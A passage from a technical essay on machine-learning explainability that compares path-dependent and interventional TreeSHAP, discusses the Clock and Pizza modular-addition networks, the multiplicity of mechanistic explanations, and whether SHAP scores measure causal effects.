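and $v(S)$ is the value of $G$ at the root. Lundberg and colleagues then give a faster algorithm that reaches the same scores without going through the subsets one by one. It explained a prediction from 1,000 trees of depth 10, with 100 inputs, in 0.08 seconds.

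The weights come from the training examples that reach a particular node, so they depend on which tests come before it.

### Two trees for one function

Suppose a model has two binary inputs. Each is 1 half the time, and they agree 90 percent of the time, so 45 percent of cases are $(1,1)$, 45 percent are $(0,0)$, and $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ make up 5 percent each. The model outputs 1 if both inputs are 1 and 0 otherwise, so its average output is 0.45.

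Tree A tests $x_1$ first. If $x_1$ is 0, it returns 0 immediately. If $x_1$ is 1, it tests $x_2$ and returns its value. Tree B does the same with the inputs swapped. Both orders fit the data equally well, so a training algorithm would choose between them by a tie-break or by chance variation in the sample.

For the input $(1,1)$ in tree A, if only $x_1$ is known, the algorithm follows the branch for $x_1=1$ and reaches the test of $x_2$. Of the training examples at that node, 90 percent have $x_2=1$, so the value is 0.9. If only $x_2$ is known, the algorithm follows both branches at the root. The branches return 0 and 1, and half the training examples went down each, so the value is 0.5. In tree B, these two values are swapped.

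| Value function or score at $(1,1)$ | Path-dependent, tree A | Path-dependent, tree B | Interventional, both trees | Conditional, both trees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $v$ with nothing known | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| $v$ with only $x_1$ known | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| $v$ with only $x_2$ known | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| $v$ with both known | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Score of $x_1$ | 0.475 | 0.075 | 0.275 | 0.275 |
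| Score of $x_2$ | 0.075 | 0.475 | 0.275 | 0.275 |

For tree A, the score of $x_1$ is 0.475, the average of its contributions when it arrives first ($0.9-0.45$) and second ($1-0.5$). The score of $x_2$ is 0.075, the average of 0.05 and 0.1. Interventional and conditional SHAP use different values for the single inputs, but both treat the inputs symmetrically, so each method splits the total of 0.55 equally between $x_1$ and $x_2$.

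The path-dependent columns mix conditional and interventional values. In tree A, the value for $x_1$ alone is conditional, because the examples at the second node have already passed the test $x_1=1$. The value for $x_2$ alone is interventional, because the counts at the root include all examples regardless of $x_2$. These counts don't reflect the fact that when $x_2=1$, the probability that $x_1=1$ is 0.9.

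Zhou, Chen and Hu (2022) call this the path dependency issue in *Shapley Computations Using Surrogate Model-Based Trees*. At each test of an unknown input, TreeSHAP in effect treats the known inputs as carrying no further information about which branch an example will take. To correct this, they fit a small model at each such test to predict the branch from the known inputs. If the predictions were accurate, the weights at tree A's root would be 0.1 and 0.9, the value for $x_2$ alone would rise to 0.9, and the two trees would receive the same scores.

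The size of the discrepancy depends on the correlation between the inputs. If they agree in a fraction $a$ of cases, their scores in tree A differ by $a-\tfrac12$, which is 0.4 here. If they agree half the time, they are independent, and each input scores 0.375 in both trees.

### Published examples

Filom, Miroshnikov and colleagues (2023), in *On Marginal Feature Attributions of Tree-Based Models*, constructed a pair of trees like this with two continuous inputs between −1 and 1. The function equals 2.03 when $x_2$ is negative. When $x_2$ is positive, it equals 1 if $x_1$ is negative and 2 if $x_1$ is positive. One tree tests $x_2$ first and the other tests $x_1$ first. In the region where the output is 1, which holds 27 percent of the data, their numbers give these scores:

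| | Score of $x_1$ | Score of $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Path-dependent, tree that tests $x_2$ first | −0.490 | −0.250 |
| Path-dependent, tree that tests $x_1$ first | −0.287 | −0.453 |
| Interventional, both trees | −0.395 | −0.345 |

The scores are negative because the output is below the average of 1.74. Path-dependent SHAP ranks the two inputs in opposite orders for the two trees.

Both trees matter even though training produces only one, because a slightly different training sample could change which one it produces. Training algorithms commonly choose the split that leaves the least variance in the resulting groups, and Filom and colleagues chose their numbers so that the two trees' first splits leave nearly the same amount, about 0.160 and 0.158. Filom and colleagues, who worked at the lender Discover Financial Services, point out that US law requires lenders to tell rejected applicants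 the main factors behind the decision. With path-dependent scores, the stated main factor could depend on which of two equivalent trees the training happened to produce.

In an example from *Fast Estimation of Partial Dependence Functions using Trees* (Liu, Steensgaard and colleagues, 2025), even the sign of a feature's score depends on which feature the tree tests first. The function outputs 10 when both inputs are low or both are high, and −5 otherwise. Of 2,500 training examples, 500 have two low inputs, 1,500 have two high ones, and each mixed group has 250. For an example with two low inputs, path-dependent TreeSHAP gives $x_1$ a score of 4.25 if the tree tests $x_1$ first and −1.25 if it tests $x_2$ first. The interventional score is 1.5 for both trees. More data would not bring the first tree's path-dependent score to 1.5, since Liu and colleagues prove that it converges to 4.25.

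Both pairs of trees were constructed as examples, so they show that the problem can occur but not how often it does. Liu and colleagues also compared methods on 96 benchmark datasets, using XGBoost, which adds up the outputs of many small trees. They broke each model's function into the separate effects of inputs and combinations of inputs, then estimated the importance of the largest effects. In 33 of the datasets, estimates from an older algorithm that weights branches as path-dependent TreeSHAP does differed by more than 30 percent from estimates made by averaging directly over the data. This suggests that the weighting often matters in practice. But the comparison measures distance from interventional values for a single model, not how much the explanations of two equivalent models would differ.

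### Which version the software uses

People can use path-dependent scores without choosing them. The SHAP library's documentation describes an "auto" setting, the default since version 0.47. Under this setting, the library computes interventional scores if the user supplies a background dataset, and otherwise uses the path-dependent method with the training counts stored in the model. The background dataset is optional, so the shortest command, which passes only the model, produces path-dependent scores.

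The previous default was nominally interventional, and *Understanding Interventional TreeSHAP* (2022) reports that the library used the interventional version whenever the user provided a reference dataset. Another current package, shapiq, defaults to the path-dependent version. According to Liu and colleagues, so do the implementations in XGBoost and LightGBM, two popular libraries for training trees. Two analysts explaining tree A at $(1,1)$ could therefore report $(0.475, 0.075)$ and $(0.275, 0.275)$, and the only difference in their code might be whether they passed in a dataset.

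### Other explainers that depend on the implementation

Like integrated gradients, interventional TreeSHAP uses the model's internals but gives equivalent models the same scores, as long as the background data are the same. It uses the tree's structure only to compute the scores faster. Filom and colleagues derive a similar shortcut for CatBoost, a library whose trees use the same test at every node of a given depth. Their formula uses the trees' internal numbers but still gives interventional scores.

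Other methods do violate implementation invariance. An older method by Saabas follows the explained example down the tree and credits each tested input with the resulting change in the average output. In tree A the average goes from 0.45 to 0.9 to 1, so $x_1$ gets 0.45 and $x_2$ gets 0.1. In tree B, $x_1$ gets 0.1 and $x_2$ gets 0.45. Filom and colleagues show that a TreeSHAP variant that leaves a tree when it reaches an unknown input also violates implementation invariance.

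Lundberg and colleagues developed TreeSHAP partly to replace Saabas's method. In their example, a disease score is 80 for patients with both fever and cough and 0 for everyone else, and a second model adds 10 for anyone with a cough. The second model's tree tests cough first. For a patient with both symptoms, Saabas's method gives cough a credit of 40 in the first model and only 25 in the second, although cough matters more in the second. TreeSHAP gives it 30 in the first and 35 in the second. The example has equal numbers of patients in all four groups, which makes the symptoms independent, so the order of the tests has no effect on TreeSHAP. When symptoms are correlated, as fever and cough usually are, the order does affect TreeSHAP.

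Deep SHAP, a fast approximation for neural networks that Lundberg and Lee proposed in 2017, can also give different scores to models with the same outputs, but for a different reason. It uses the rules of DeepLIFT, which gave different scores to the two equivalent ReLU networks in the previous section. With the single baseline $(0,0)$, Deep SHAP gives the same scores as DeepLIFT, although the exact Shapley values are the same for both networks. Sundararajan and colleagues explain that DeepLIFT replaces rates of change with ratios of finite changes, for which the chain rule doesn't hold in general, so the result can depend on the network's intermediate steps. In practice Deep SHAP averages over many baselines, but this isn't guaranteed to cancel the differences.

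### Whether the scores describe the structure

Filom et al. and Liu et al. both treat this dependence as a flaw because they want explanations of the model function. Someone interested in mechanism might welcome it, because trees A and B work differently and path-dependent TreeSHAP gives them different scores. An engineer who knew the population, and knew that the tree was either A or B, could correctly infer from $(0.475, 0.075)$ that it was A, which no score based only on outputs would allow.

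The inference relies on knowing the two candidates, however. Consider a third tree, C, for the same population. It tests $x_2$ first and then $x_1$, and its outputs are

| Input $(x_1,x_2)$ | $(0,0)$ | $(1,0)$ | $(0,1)$ | $(1,1)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output of tree C | 0 | 4/3 | −4/3 | 1 |

Tree C's average output is also 0.45. At $(1,1)$, its value with only $x_1$ known is $\tfrac12\cdot1+\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac43$, or about 1.167, and with only $x_2$ known it is $0.9\cdot1-0.1\cdot\tfrac43$, or about 0.767. The scores are exactly $(0.475, 0.075)$, the same as for tree A. Tree A tests $x_1$ first and tree C does not, so a reader can't tell from the larger score which feature a tree tests first.

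Querying the model at $(1,0)$ would distinguish A from C, and the scores could then help to distinguish A from B. But the scores aren't a reliable way to tell A from B, even with full knowledge of the function. If the inputs were independent, A and B would get identical scores. If a model averaged the outputs of A and B, as a random forest averages its trees, its scores would be $(0.275, 0.275)$, because SHAP scores average along with the outputs. A reader couldn't tell from those scores that the model contained trees with opposite orders.

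The scores can also misrepresent a step that is visible in the tree. At $(0,1)$, tree A returns 0 after testing only $x_1$. Path-dependent TreeSHAP still gives $x_2$ a score of 0.025, because knowing $x_2$ would slightly raise the expected output if $x_1$ were unknown. The score is reasonable under SHAP's definition of a contribution, but it hides the fact that the tree never used $x_2$ for this example.

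Anyone who can run path-dependent TreeSHAP already has the tree and could look up which test comes first, but this is impractical for a model with a thousand trees. *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) makes this point in favour of TreeSHAP, noting that the decision path is unhelpful for most models, particularly those with many trees. The paper proposes combining explanations of many predictions to understand "global model structure". It also describes the result as a more detailed and accurate picture of model behaviour. The second description fits better because scores collected over a dataset can show which inputs matter for which cases but need not show how the trees produce those effects, as the averaged trees illustrate.

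*Survey of explainable machine learning with visual and granular methods beyond quasi-explanations* (2020) makes a related objection to an example in which TreeSHAP breaks a predicted mortality rate of 4 into $2.5+0.5+3-2$. The survey calls this a black-box explanation because the user isn't told where the four numbers come from or why adding them makes sense. The objection also applies to tree A, which outputs 1 at $(1,1)$ by running two tests, not by adding 0.45, 0.475 and 0.075.

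## Two trained networks that add numbers: how much outputs reveal about mechanism

The circuits and trees in the previous sections were designed to have identical outputs. Training doesn't guarantee this. It pushes a network towards the right answers but leaves other details of its behaviour open, and those details might show how the network works. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) provides a good test case. Zhong and colleagues trained small networks to add whole numbers modulo 59, which means the count returns to 0 on reaching 59, as the hour hand of a clock starts again after 12. There are 3,481 possible pairs of numbers to add. The networks learned from 80 percent of them, and Zhong and colleagues kept only the networks that added all the remaining pairs correctly.

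The networks were one-layer transformers, a small version of the architecture behind language models. Each network first replaces each number with an embedding, a list of learned values. An attention step then combines the two embeddings, and a layer of ReLU units processes the result. Finally, the network gives each of the 59 possible answers a score, called a logit, and predicts the answer with the highest logit. In the standard version, the network uses the embeddings to calculate how much attention to give each one. In a simplified version, Zhong and colleagues fixed the attention at a constant, so this step does little more than add the embeddings.

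### The Clock and Pizza algorithms

Both versions often learn embeddings that place the numbers around a circle. On one such circle, the number $a$ has the position

$$E_a=(\cos wa,\ \sin wa),\qquad w=2\pi k/59,$$

where the whole number $k$ determines how far apart neighbouring numbers lie. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) describes this circular arrangement as a robust regularity across studies of modular addition. It isn't universal, though. Only 34 percent of the one-layer transformers that Zhong and colleagues trained met their strict test for circular embeddings, and they left the others, some of which had line-like or twisted embeddings, for later study.

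The Clock algorithm, which Nanda and colleagues had described earlier, adds the two angles. It uses the identity $\cos w(a+b)=\cos wa\cos wb-\sin wa\sin wb$ and the matching one for the sine. The logit for a candidate answer $c$ is then

$$Q_{\text{Clock}}=\cos\bigl(w(a+b-c)\bigr),$$

which is largest when $c$ is the correct sum. This method has to multiply values from one embedding by values from the other. Standard attention can do that, because it multiplies embeddings by weights that themselves depend on the embeddings.

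The Pizza algorithm averages the two embeddings instead, which gives the midpoint of the straight line between them. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre of the circle, so the direction of the midpoint identifies the answer. That direction is half the angle of the answer, or exactly opposite to it, and the network has to double it. It can do so approximately with absolute values, since $|\cos t|-|\sin t|\approx\cos 2t$, and two ReLU units can compute an absolute value. The resulting logit is

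$$Q_{\text{Pizza}}=\bigl|\cos\bigl(w(a-b)/2\bigr)\bigr|\,\cos\bigl(w(a+b-c)\bigr).$$

The extra factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre, which is large when $a$ and $b$ are close together on the circle and small when they are nearly opposite.

On an ordinary clock face, $10+3=1$. The Clock algorithm adds the angles for 10 and 3, 300° and 90°, to get 390°, which is the same direction as 30°, or one o'clock. The Pizza algorithm takes the midpoint of the two positions, $(0.5,-0.866)$ and $(0,1)$, which is $(0.25,0.067)$, in the direction 15°. It then subtracts the absolute values of the midpoint's coordinates to get $0.25-0.067=0.183$. The same calculation with the axes turned by 45° gives 0.095. The point $(0.183,0.095)$ lies at about 27°, and the nearest hour is again one o'clock.

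The next table applies the two logit formulas to three sums that all equal 1 on the clock face. The runner-up is the wrong answer with the highest logit.

| Sum | Clock logit for 1 | Pizza logit for 1 | Pizza's lead over the runner-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0+1$ | 1 | 0.97 | 0.13 |
| $11+2$ | 1 | 0.71 | 0.09 |
| $10+3$ | 1 | 0.26 | 0.03 |

For $9+3$ and $10+4$ the midpoint is at the centre, so a single Pizza circle can't distinguish the two sums. With 59 numbers, no two are exactly opposite, but nearly opposite pairs cause a similar problem. The networks avoid this problem by using several circles with different spacings. A Pizza network got every sum right with six circles, but only 32.8 percent when Zhong and colleagues reduced it to one.

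Networks with constant attention tend to learn the Pizza algorithm, and networks with standard attention tend to learn the Clock. Zhong and colleagues also trained networks with attention between these extremes and found a fairly sharp switch from Pizza to Clock as attention increased. Wider networks switched at higher levels of attention. However, the architecture doesn't fully determine the algorithm. After several tries with a very wide network and full attention, Zhong and colleagues obtained one that met their definition of a Pizza.

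### Two diagnostics

Zhong and colleagues proposed two measures for telling the algorithms apart. Distance irrelevance uses $L_{a,b}$, the logit that the network gives to the correct answer for the pair $(a,b)$:

$$q=\frac{\tfrac{1}{p}\sum_{d}\mathrm{std}\{L_{i,i+d}\}}{\mathrm{std}\{L_{i,j}\}},$$

where $p$ is 59 and std is the standard deviation. The numerator measures how much the logit varies among pairs that are the same distance $d$ apart, averaged over all distances. The denominator measures how much it varies over all pairs. In an ideal Pizza network, pairs at the same distance have the same logit, so $q$ is 0. The Pizza network that Zhong and colleagues examined most closely had a value of 0.17 and the Clock network had 0.85. They give 0 to 0.4 as the typical range for Pizzas and 0.4 to 1 for Clocks.

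Gradient symmetricity measures whether a small change to one embedding has the same effect as the same change to the other:

$$s_g=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{(a,b,c)\in S}\mathrm{sim}\!\left(\frac{\partial Q_{abc}}{\partial E_a},\frac{\partial Q_{abc}}{\partial E_b}\right).$$

Each derivative lists how fast the logit for $c$ changes as the values in one embedding change. The function sim is cosine similarity, which is 1 when the two derivatives point in the same direction, and $S$ is a sample of inputs and candidate answers. The Pizza algorithm uses only the average of the embeddings, so changing either one has the same effect, whereas the Clock algorithm multiplies them, so the effect of changing one depends on the other. The Pizza network's value was 99.37 percent and the Clock network's was 33.36 percent.

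Calculating distance irrelevance requires only submitting all 3,481 input pairs and reading the output logits. Gradient symmetricity requires access to the embeddings, because the inputs are separate symbols that can't be changed by small amounts. For example, a researcher can slightly change the embedding of 10 but can't enter a number slightly larger than 10.

### What SHAP would make of the two networks

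The invariance argument assumed that two models had the same outputs. The Clock and Pizza networks meet that condition only if "output" means the final answer, since they give the same answer to every sum but their logits differ. Their distance irrelevance also differs, so someone could tell them apart without looking inside them.

Zhong and colleagues did not test LIME or SHAP, but their formulas are simple enough to work out what interventional SHAP would give on the 12-hour clock if every number were equally likely. Suppose first that SHAP explains only whether a network answers 1. One pair in twelve has that answer, and knowing one of the two numbers doesn't change the proportion. The value function is therefore $\tfrac1{12}$ until both numbers are known, and then it is 1 for any pair that sums to 1. Each number in such a pair scores $\tfrac{11}{24}$, or about 0.46. The scores are the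 same for $0+1$ and $10+3$, and for any network that always answers correctly.

If SHAP explains the logit for 1 instead, the scores differ between the two formulas. Under both, the logit averages to zero over all pairs, and when the two numbers sum to 1, each number's SHAP score is half the logit. With the Clock formula, each number scores 0.5 for every sum in the table. With the Pizza formula, each scores 0.48 for $0+1$ but 0.13 for $10+3$. SHAP scores can therefore partly reflect the mechanism when the models' logits do.

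A reader could not recognise the trace from a single explanation. Someone who saw 0.13 for each number would learn that the network gave this answer a low logit and that both numbers mattered equally. The pattern appears only when many sums are sorted by the difference between the two numbers. Zhong and colleagues had a reason to sort them that way, because they had compared the networks' logits with the formulas of candidate algorithms. LIME and SHAP give one score to $a$ and one to $b$, and neither method identifies $a-b$ as a quantity to examine.

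Even with the right hypothesis, the trace is indirect evidence of the mechanism. An engineer could multiply all the logits of an ideal Clock network by the Pizza factor $|\cos(w(a-b)/2)|$ and get the Pizza logits exactly. The two networks would then compute the same function, and no query could distinguish them. Zhong and colleagues also prove that the factor $\cos(w(a-b)/2)$ appears whenever a network combines the coordinates of the two embeddings linearly and treats $a$ and $b$ alike. They therefore define a Pizza more by its output pattern than by its exact circuit. A low distance irrelevance thus indicates that a network uses one of a family of related computations.

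To learn more, the researchers had to examine the networks' internals. When they isolated individual circles in the Pizza network's embeddings, the Pizza formula explained about 99 percent of the variance in the logits, and the Clock formula about 75 percent. They also traced the weights of a related network without attention from the embeddings to the answer, and found that nearly every hidden unit served just one circle.

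### One algorithm or two

Later researchers have questioned whether these networks use two different algorithms. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that both kinds carry out an approximate form of the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders on division by several others. In one Pizza network, for example, the activations of a group of neurons rise and fall 15 times over the 59 numbers, so a neuron that responds strongly to one number also responds strongly to numbers about 4 away. The group therefore indicates roughly where a number falls in a cycle of 4. Other groups have cycles of other lengths, and together the groups single out one answer. The paper finds the same pattern in a Clock network and treats the differences between the two kinds as low-level.

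Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, examined the Clock and Pizza networks that Zhong and colleagues had published. They grouped the neurons in the first layer after attention by frequency, then looked at the shape that each group's values form over all the sums. If the Clock network had added the angles by this layer, its values should form a circle. In both networks the values formed a filled disc, as the midpoints of the Pizza algorithm do. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the Clock is possible in theory but doesn't arise naturally in training.

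They also calculated both diagnostics for many newly trained networks, using every combination of inputs and answers instead of a sample. Neither diagnostic always separated networks with standard attention from those with constant attention. Networks that place the two embeddings side by side, with no attention step, had high distance irrelevance and low gradient symmetricity. Under the original criteria, these values indicate a Clock, but the networks' first layer represents the two numbers as separate angles and hasn't added them. The diagnostics were designed to choose between two mechanisms, and a third could produce the same values.

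The case for a single algorithm has limits too. In their own comparison, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues still found a substantial difference between the two attention types in gradient symmetricity, with a statistical distance of 0.775 between the two distributions, compared with 0.208 for distance irrelevance. They also report that some neurons in the standard-attention networks contain an extra term that depends on the sum of the inputs, and they describe attention as a weak source of non-linearity. The networks are very similar at the level of discs and circles but still differ in some ways at the level of individual neurons, so whether they use "the same algorithm" depends on how much detail an account has to include. Researchers' understanding of the published networks changed between 2023 and 2025 because of a different analysis of their internal values, while the networks' outputs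 stayed the same.

### Whether there is one mechanism to find

Critics could argue that if researchers with full access to a tiny network disagree about its algorithm, there may be no single internal structure for LIME and SHAP to miss. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested this possibility in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, using networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed exclusive or (XOR), which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. A program can compute XOR in several ways. It could check that at least one input is true and that they aren't both true, or check separately for each of the two cases where only one is true.

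The search followed the two main strategies researchers use on larger networks. The first is to find a part of the network that reproduces the behaviour, then interpret its neurons. Méloux and colleagues removed neurons and connections in every possible combination and found 85 subnetworks that still computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for ways to interpret all the neurons in each subnetwork as logic gates consistent with their activations, and found 536 per subnetwork on average, or more than 45,000 in all.

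The second strategy starts with an algorithm and looks for neurons that, when patched, behave like the algorithm's intermediate values. Méloux and colleagues tried only two algorithms and found 159 placements with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, some for each algorithm. Patching tests alone could not determine which algorithm the network used, or where.

The problem was worse in larger networks. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 under the first strategy and from 8 to 3,700 under the second. Training a network on several logic gates at once, up to about four, reduced the number but didn't remove the problem. In a somewhat larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid subnetworks. These networks are all very small, and Méloux and colleagues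 acknowledge that large language models might behave differently, though they think someone would have to show why.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, identified a more general difficulty. A network can spread an algorithm's intermediate value across a whole layer instead of storing it in particular neurons, so researchers use an alignment map, a reversible function that converts the layer's activations into a new set of quantities. They patch one of those quantities, then convert the result back into activations. Most studies allow only linear maps, which amount to rotations of the layer's values.

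Sutter and colleagues prove that if the map can be any reversible function, under certain assumptions every algorithm for a task matches every network that performs it. The most important assumptions are that each layer keeps enough information to recover the input exactly and that changing its activations can produce any output. An arbitrarily complicated map can recover the input from each activation and arrange the new quantities so that every patch gives the result expected from the algorithm. The match then comes from the map and is no evidence of how the network computes.

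Their experiments suggest that this problem can arise in practice. In one task, a language model had to complete sentences in which one of two named people gives something to the other. With non-linear maps, a simple algorithm for the task perfectly matched untrained, randomly initialised models. It also matched, though less well, two small trained models that had never learned the task. In a separate experiment on comparing two pairs, the most complex map reached more than 80 percent accuracy with an untrained network.

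The earlier patching test rejected the hypothesis that the hand-built circuit A works like circuit B, because some inputs that give B different intermediate values give A identical ones. No map, however complicated, can turn identical values into different ones. The theorem doesn't apply here because it assumes that a layer keeps information that circuit A discards.

### Replies to the problem of many explanations

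Sutter and colleagues point out that a perfect map may be an extreme case of overfitting. When they trained a map on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with different names, the match broke down. A map that had captured how the model handles names should have worked on the new ones too. Testing on new cases therefore helps guard against overfitting, although their maps did generalise to unseen data in other experiments.

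A second safeguard is to restrict the map. As a medium-sized language model learned the names task, the success of linear maps roughly followed the model's performance, while a powerful non-linear map scored almost perfectly throughout training. Sutter and colleagues say they cannot formally justify the intuition that this makes linear maps more trustworthy. There is also evidence that networks store some information non-linearly, which a researcher who allows only linear maps could miss.

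One could also accept several explanations. Méloux and colleagues note that the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics use different basic quantities but make the same predictions. On this pragmatic view, an account of a network is good enough if it lets people predict and control what the network does. LIME and SHAP still don't meet this lower standard for internal explanations. An account that correctly predicts the effects of internal edits gives people a kind of control that input scores can't, even if another account predicts those effects equally well. Any explanation that passes patching tests must also match the outputs, so evidence from outputs alone leaves at least as many possible explanations.

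Researchers who want a single answer need stricter tests. One criterion Méloux and colleagues discuss is causal faithfulness, which requires checking that the parts an explanation leaves out have no effect. A subnetwork that computes XOR by itself might pass every test on its own neurons even though the rest of the network also influences the output.

### Tests on systems with a known mechanism

To check whether a stricter test works, researchers need systems whose correct explanation they already know. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues, 2026) assembles ten, including logic circuits, a simulated gas, a population of predators and prey, a classic computer processor and a transformer compiled from a written program. Each system comes with a valid simplified explanation and deliberately broken versions of it. A good test should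 give the valid explanation a low error and the broken ones a high error.

The benchmark compares more than thirty such measures. It classes LIME and SHAP as approximations to "functional" validity, meaning that an explanation reproduces a system's response to its inputs. Functional criteria, in the benchmark's words, "remain agnostic to internal mechanisms". Functional measures did not reliably separate valid explanations from invalid ones, and neither did measures based on outputs alone or on the information in internal states. Measures based on internal interventions did better, but not all were good enough. Interchange intervention accuracy, for example, detected the error in only two of six experiments with carefully hidden errors.

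The benchmark's new measure, Causal Abstraction Error, detected all six. It sets several internal variables at once and compares the system's response with the explanation's prediction. It also disturbs the variables that the explanation leaves out. Without that last step, the measure missed the errors in two of the experiments, including one where an omitted variable influenced the result. For most systems, about 30 interventions were enough to detect a broken explanation.

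These results show that internal tests can identify a wrong mechanism when the right one is available for comparison. They don't establish which explanation to prefer in an ordinary trained network. The measure takes the explanation and its map to the system as given, and Méloux and colleagues concede that someone could still construct a contrived map that passes. Rare errors also take more interventions to find. In the compiled transformer, which ranks the numbers in a list by size, one false explanation was wrong only when the first number was the smallest. That case is rarer in longer lists, and the number of interventions needed to catch the error grew in proportion to the list's length.

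## A model that ignores one of its inputs: SHAP as a measure of causal effect

We have to test a network's internal values to find out how it adds numbers. Whether changing an input changes the prediction is a simpler causal question that we can answer using only inputs and outputs. SHAP values can most plausibly be read as causal when they are used to answer this simpler question, but that reading depends on the value function, as a model that ignores one of its inputs shows.

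This example uses the same population as the two decision trees, with two binary inputs that are each equal to 1 in half of cases and agree in 90 percent of cases. The model is now $f(x_1,x_2)=x_1$. It outputs 1 at $(1,1)$ and 0.5 on average, so SHAP divides the difference of 0.5 between the inputs.

Interventional and conditional SHAP compute different expected outputs only when $x_2$ is known and $x_1$ is not. Interventional SHAP holds $x_2$ at 1 and draws $x_1$ from its overall distribution, so the expected output is 0.5. Conditional SHAP draws $x_1$ only from cases where $x_2=1$. In 90 percent of those cases, $x_1$ is also 1, so the expected output is 0.9.

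| At $(1,1)$ | Interventional | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| $v$ with nothing known | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| $v$ with only $x_1$ known | 1 | 1 |
| $v$ with only $x_2$ known | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| $v$ with both known | 1 | 1 |
| Change when $x_1$ arrives first, second | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.1 |
| Change when $x_2$ arrives first, second | 0, 0 | 0.4, 0 |
| Score of $x_1$ | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Score of $x_2$ | 0 | 0.2 |

Conditional SHAP gives 0.2 to $x_2$, which the model never uses. At $(1,0)$ the model still outputs 1, but the value with only $x_2$ known drops to 0.1, and the conditional scores become 0.7 for $x_1$ and −0.2 for $x_2$. A reader who took −0.2 as a causal effect would expect the prediction to rise if $x_2$ changed from 0 to 1, but it would stay at 1. The interventional scores at $(1,0)$ are still 0.5 and 0.

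### Feeding a model chosen values as an intervention

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue that the interventional version is the right one because an algorithm's inputs are causes of its output. They distinguish the true features of a person or object from the values entered into the algorithm. The two are normally equal, but a clerk can enter a different temperature for a patient without changing the patient or the other entries on the form.

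Their notation for this comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who writes $do(X=x)$ for setting a variable from outside, as opposed to observing that it has the value $x$. If $X_T$ are the inputs that we set and $X_{\bar T}$ are the rest, then

$$E[Y\mid do(X_T=x_T)]=E[f(x_T,X_{\bar T})].$$

The right-hand side is the value function of interventional SHAP, which keeps the remaining inputs as they normally occur together. To use it, we need to know only that the inputs cause the output, not how temperature, age and blood pressure affect each other in patients.

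Observing an input's value, unlike setting it, can tell us about the other inputs. Suppose a hidden factor drives three inputs at once. Learning that $x_1$ is high makes high values of $x_2$ and $x_3$ more likely, so the expected output can change even if the model gives $x_1$ no weight. Conditional SHAP credits $x_1$ with that change. Janzing and his co-authors argue that the interventional calculation, which Lundberg and Lee treated as an approximation, is the correct quantity, and that efforts to improve SHAP with better conditional estimates were misguided.

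Their argument becomes more concrete if we write out a single step of interventional SHAP. Let $r$ be a row drawn at random from the data. When input $i$ joins the inputs in $S$, the value changes by

$$v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)=E_r\bigl[f(x_S,\,x_i,\,r_{\text{rest}})-f(x_S,\,r_i,\,r_{\text{rest}})\bigr].$$

The two runs inside the bracket differ only in input $i$, which has its actual value in one and the random row's value in the other. Each bracket is therefore an input effect in the strict sense, and the SHAP score is an average of many such effects. For $x_1$ at $(1,1)$, half of the random rows have $x_1=0$ and give an effect of 1, and the other half have $x_1=1$ and give an effect of 0. The average is 0.5, although changing $x_1$ from 1 to 0 would lower the output by 1.

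Janzing and colleagues also ran numerical tests on linear models. They took each input's true attribution to be its weight times its distance from its average. In one test, they drew four features at random from smartphone motion data, trained a linear model to predict one from the other three, and repeated this 1,000 times. Interventional scores came much closer to the assumed attributions than conditional scores did. This is weaker support for interventional SHAP than it looks, because the assumed attributions come from the formula for interventional SHAP on a linear model, and someone who favoured conditional SHAP would reject them. The tests show that the two versions can differ noticeably on real data, but the reason to prefer one is the causal argument.

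That argument concerns causes of the model's output, not causes of the disease or event that the model predicts. In *Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation*, Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2024) give the example of a model that predicts drownings from ice-cream sales. Raising the sales figure raises the prediction, although ice-cream sales do not cause drownings. They prove that the inputs with a non-zero average effect on a model's output are exactly the outcome's direct causes under four conditions: no relevant variable is missing, no input is a consequence of the outcome, the statistical dependencies in the data match the causal graph, and the model reproduces the conditional probabilities exactly. Janzing's reading of interventional SHAP requires none of these demanding conditions because it makes claims only about the model's output.

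### What a score of zero shows

An input that never affects the output always gets an interventional score of 0, since every bracket in the formula is 0. Conditional SHAP can give such an input a nonzero score. This is consistent with Shapley's axiom that a player who adds nothing gets nothing, because, as Janzing and colleagues explain, the axiom applies to the value function, not to the model. In the conditional game, $x_2$ adds 0.4 when it arrives first.

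Under either version, a score of 0 doesn't imply that the model ignores the input. In a linear model, an input equal to its average scores 0 under interventional SHAP, however large its weight. Janzing and colleagues accept this, because such an input doesn't move the prediction away from the average. *Null importance* (2026) makes the general point that the meaning of a zero score depends entirely on the value function.

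We also can't tell from a score of zero whether the model reads the input. Consider a circuit that first computes $s=x_1+x_2$ and then outputs $s-x_2$. Its output is always $x_1$, so its interventional scores at $(1,1)$ are 0.5 and 0, as before. But the circuit reads $x_2$ twice, and the two uses cancel, which activation patching reveals. The intermediate value $s$ is 2 at $(1,1)$ and 1 at $(1,0)$. If we run the circuit on $(1,1)$ and replace $s$ with 1, the output falls from 1 to 0, even though $x_1$ is 1 in both runs.

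### The case for crediting an ignored input

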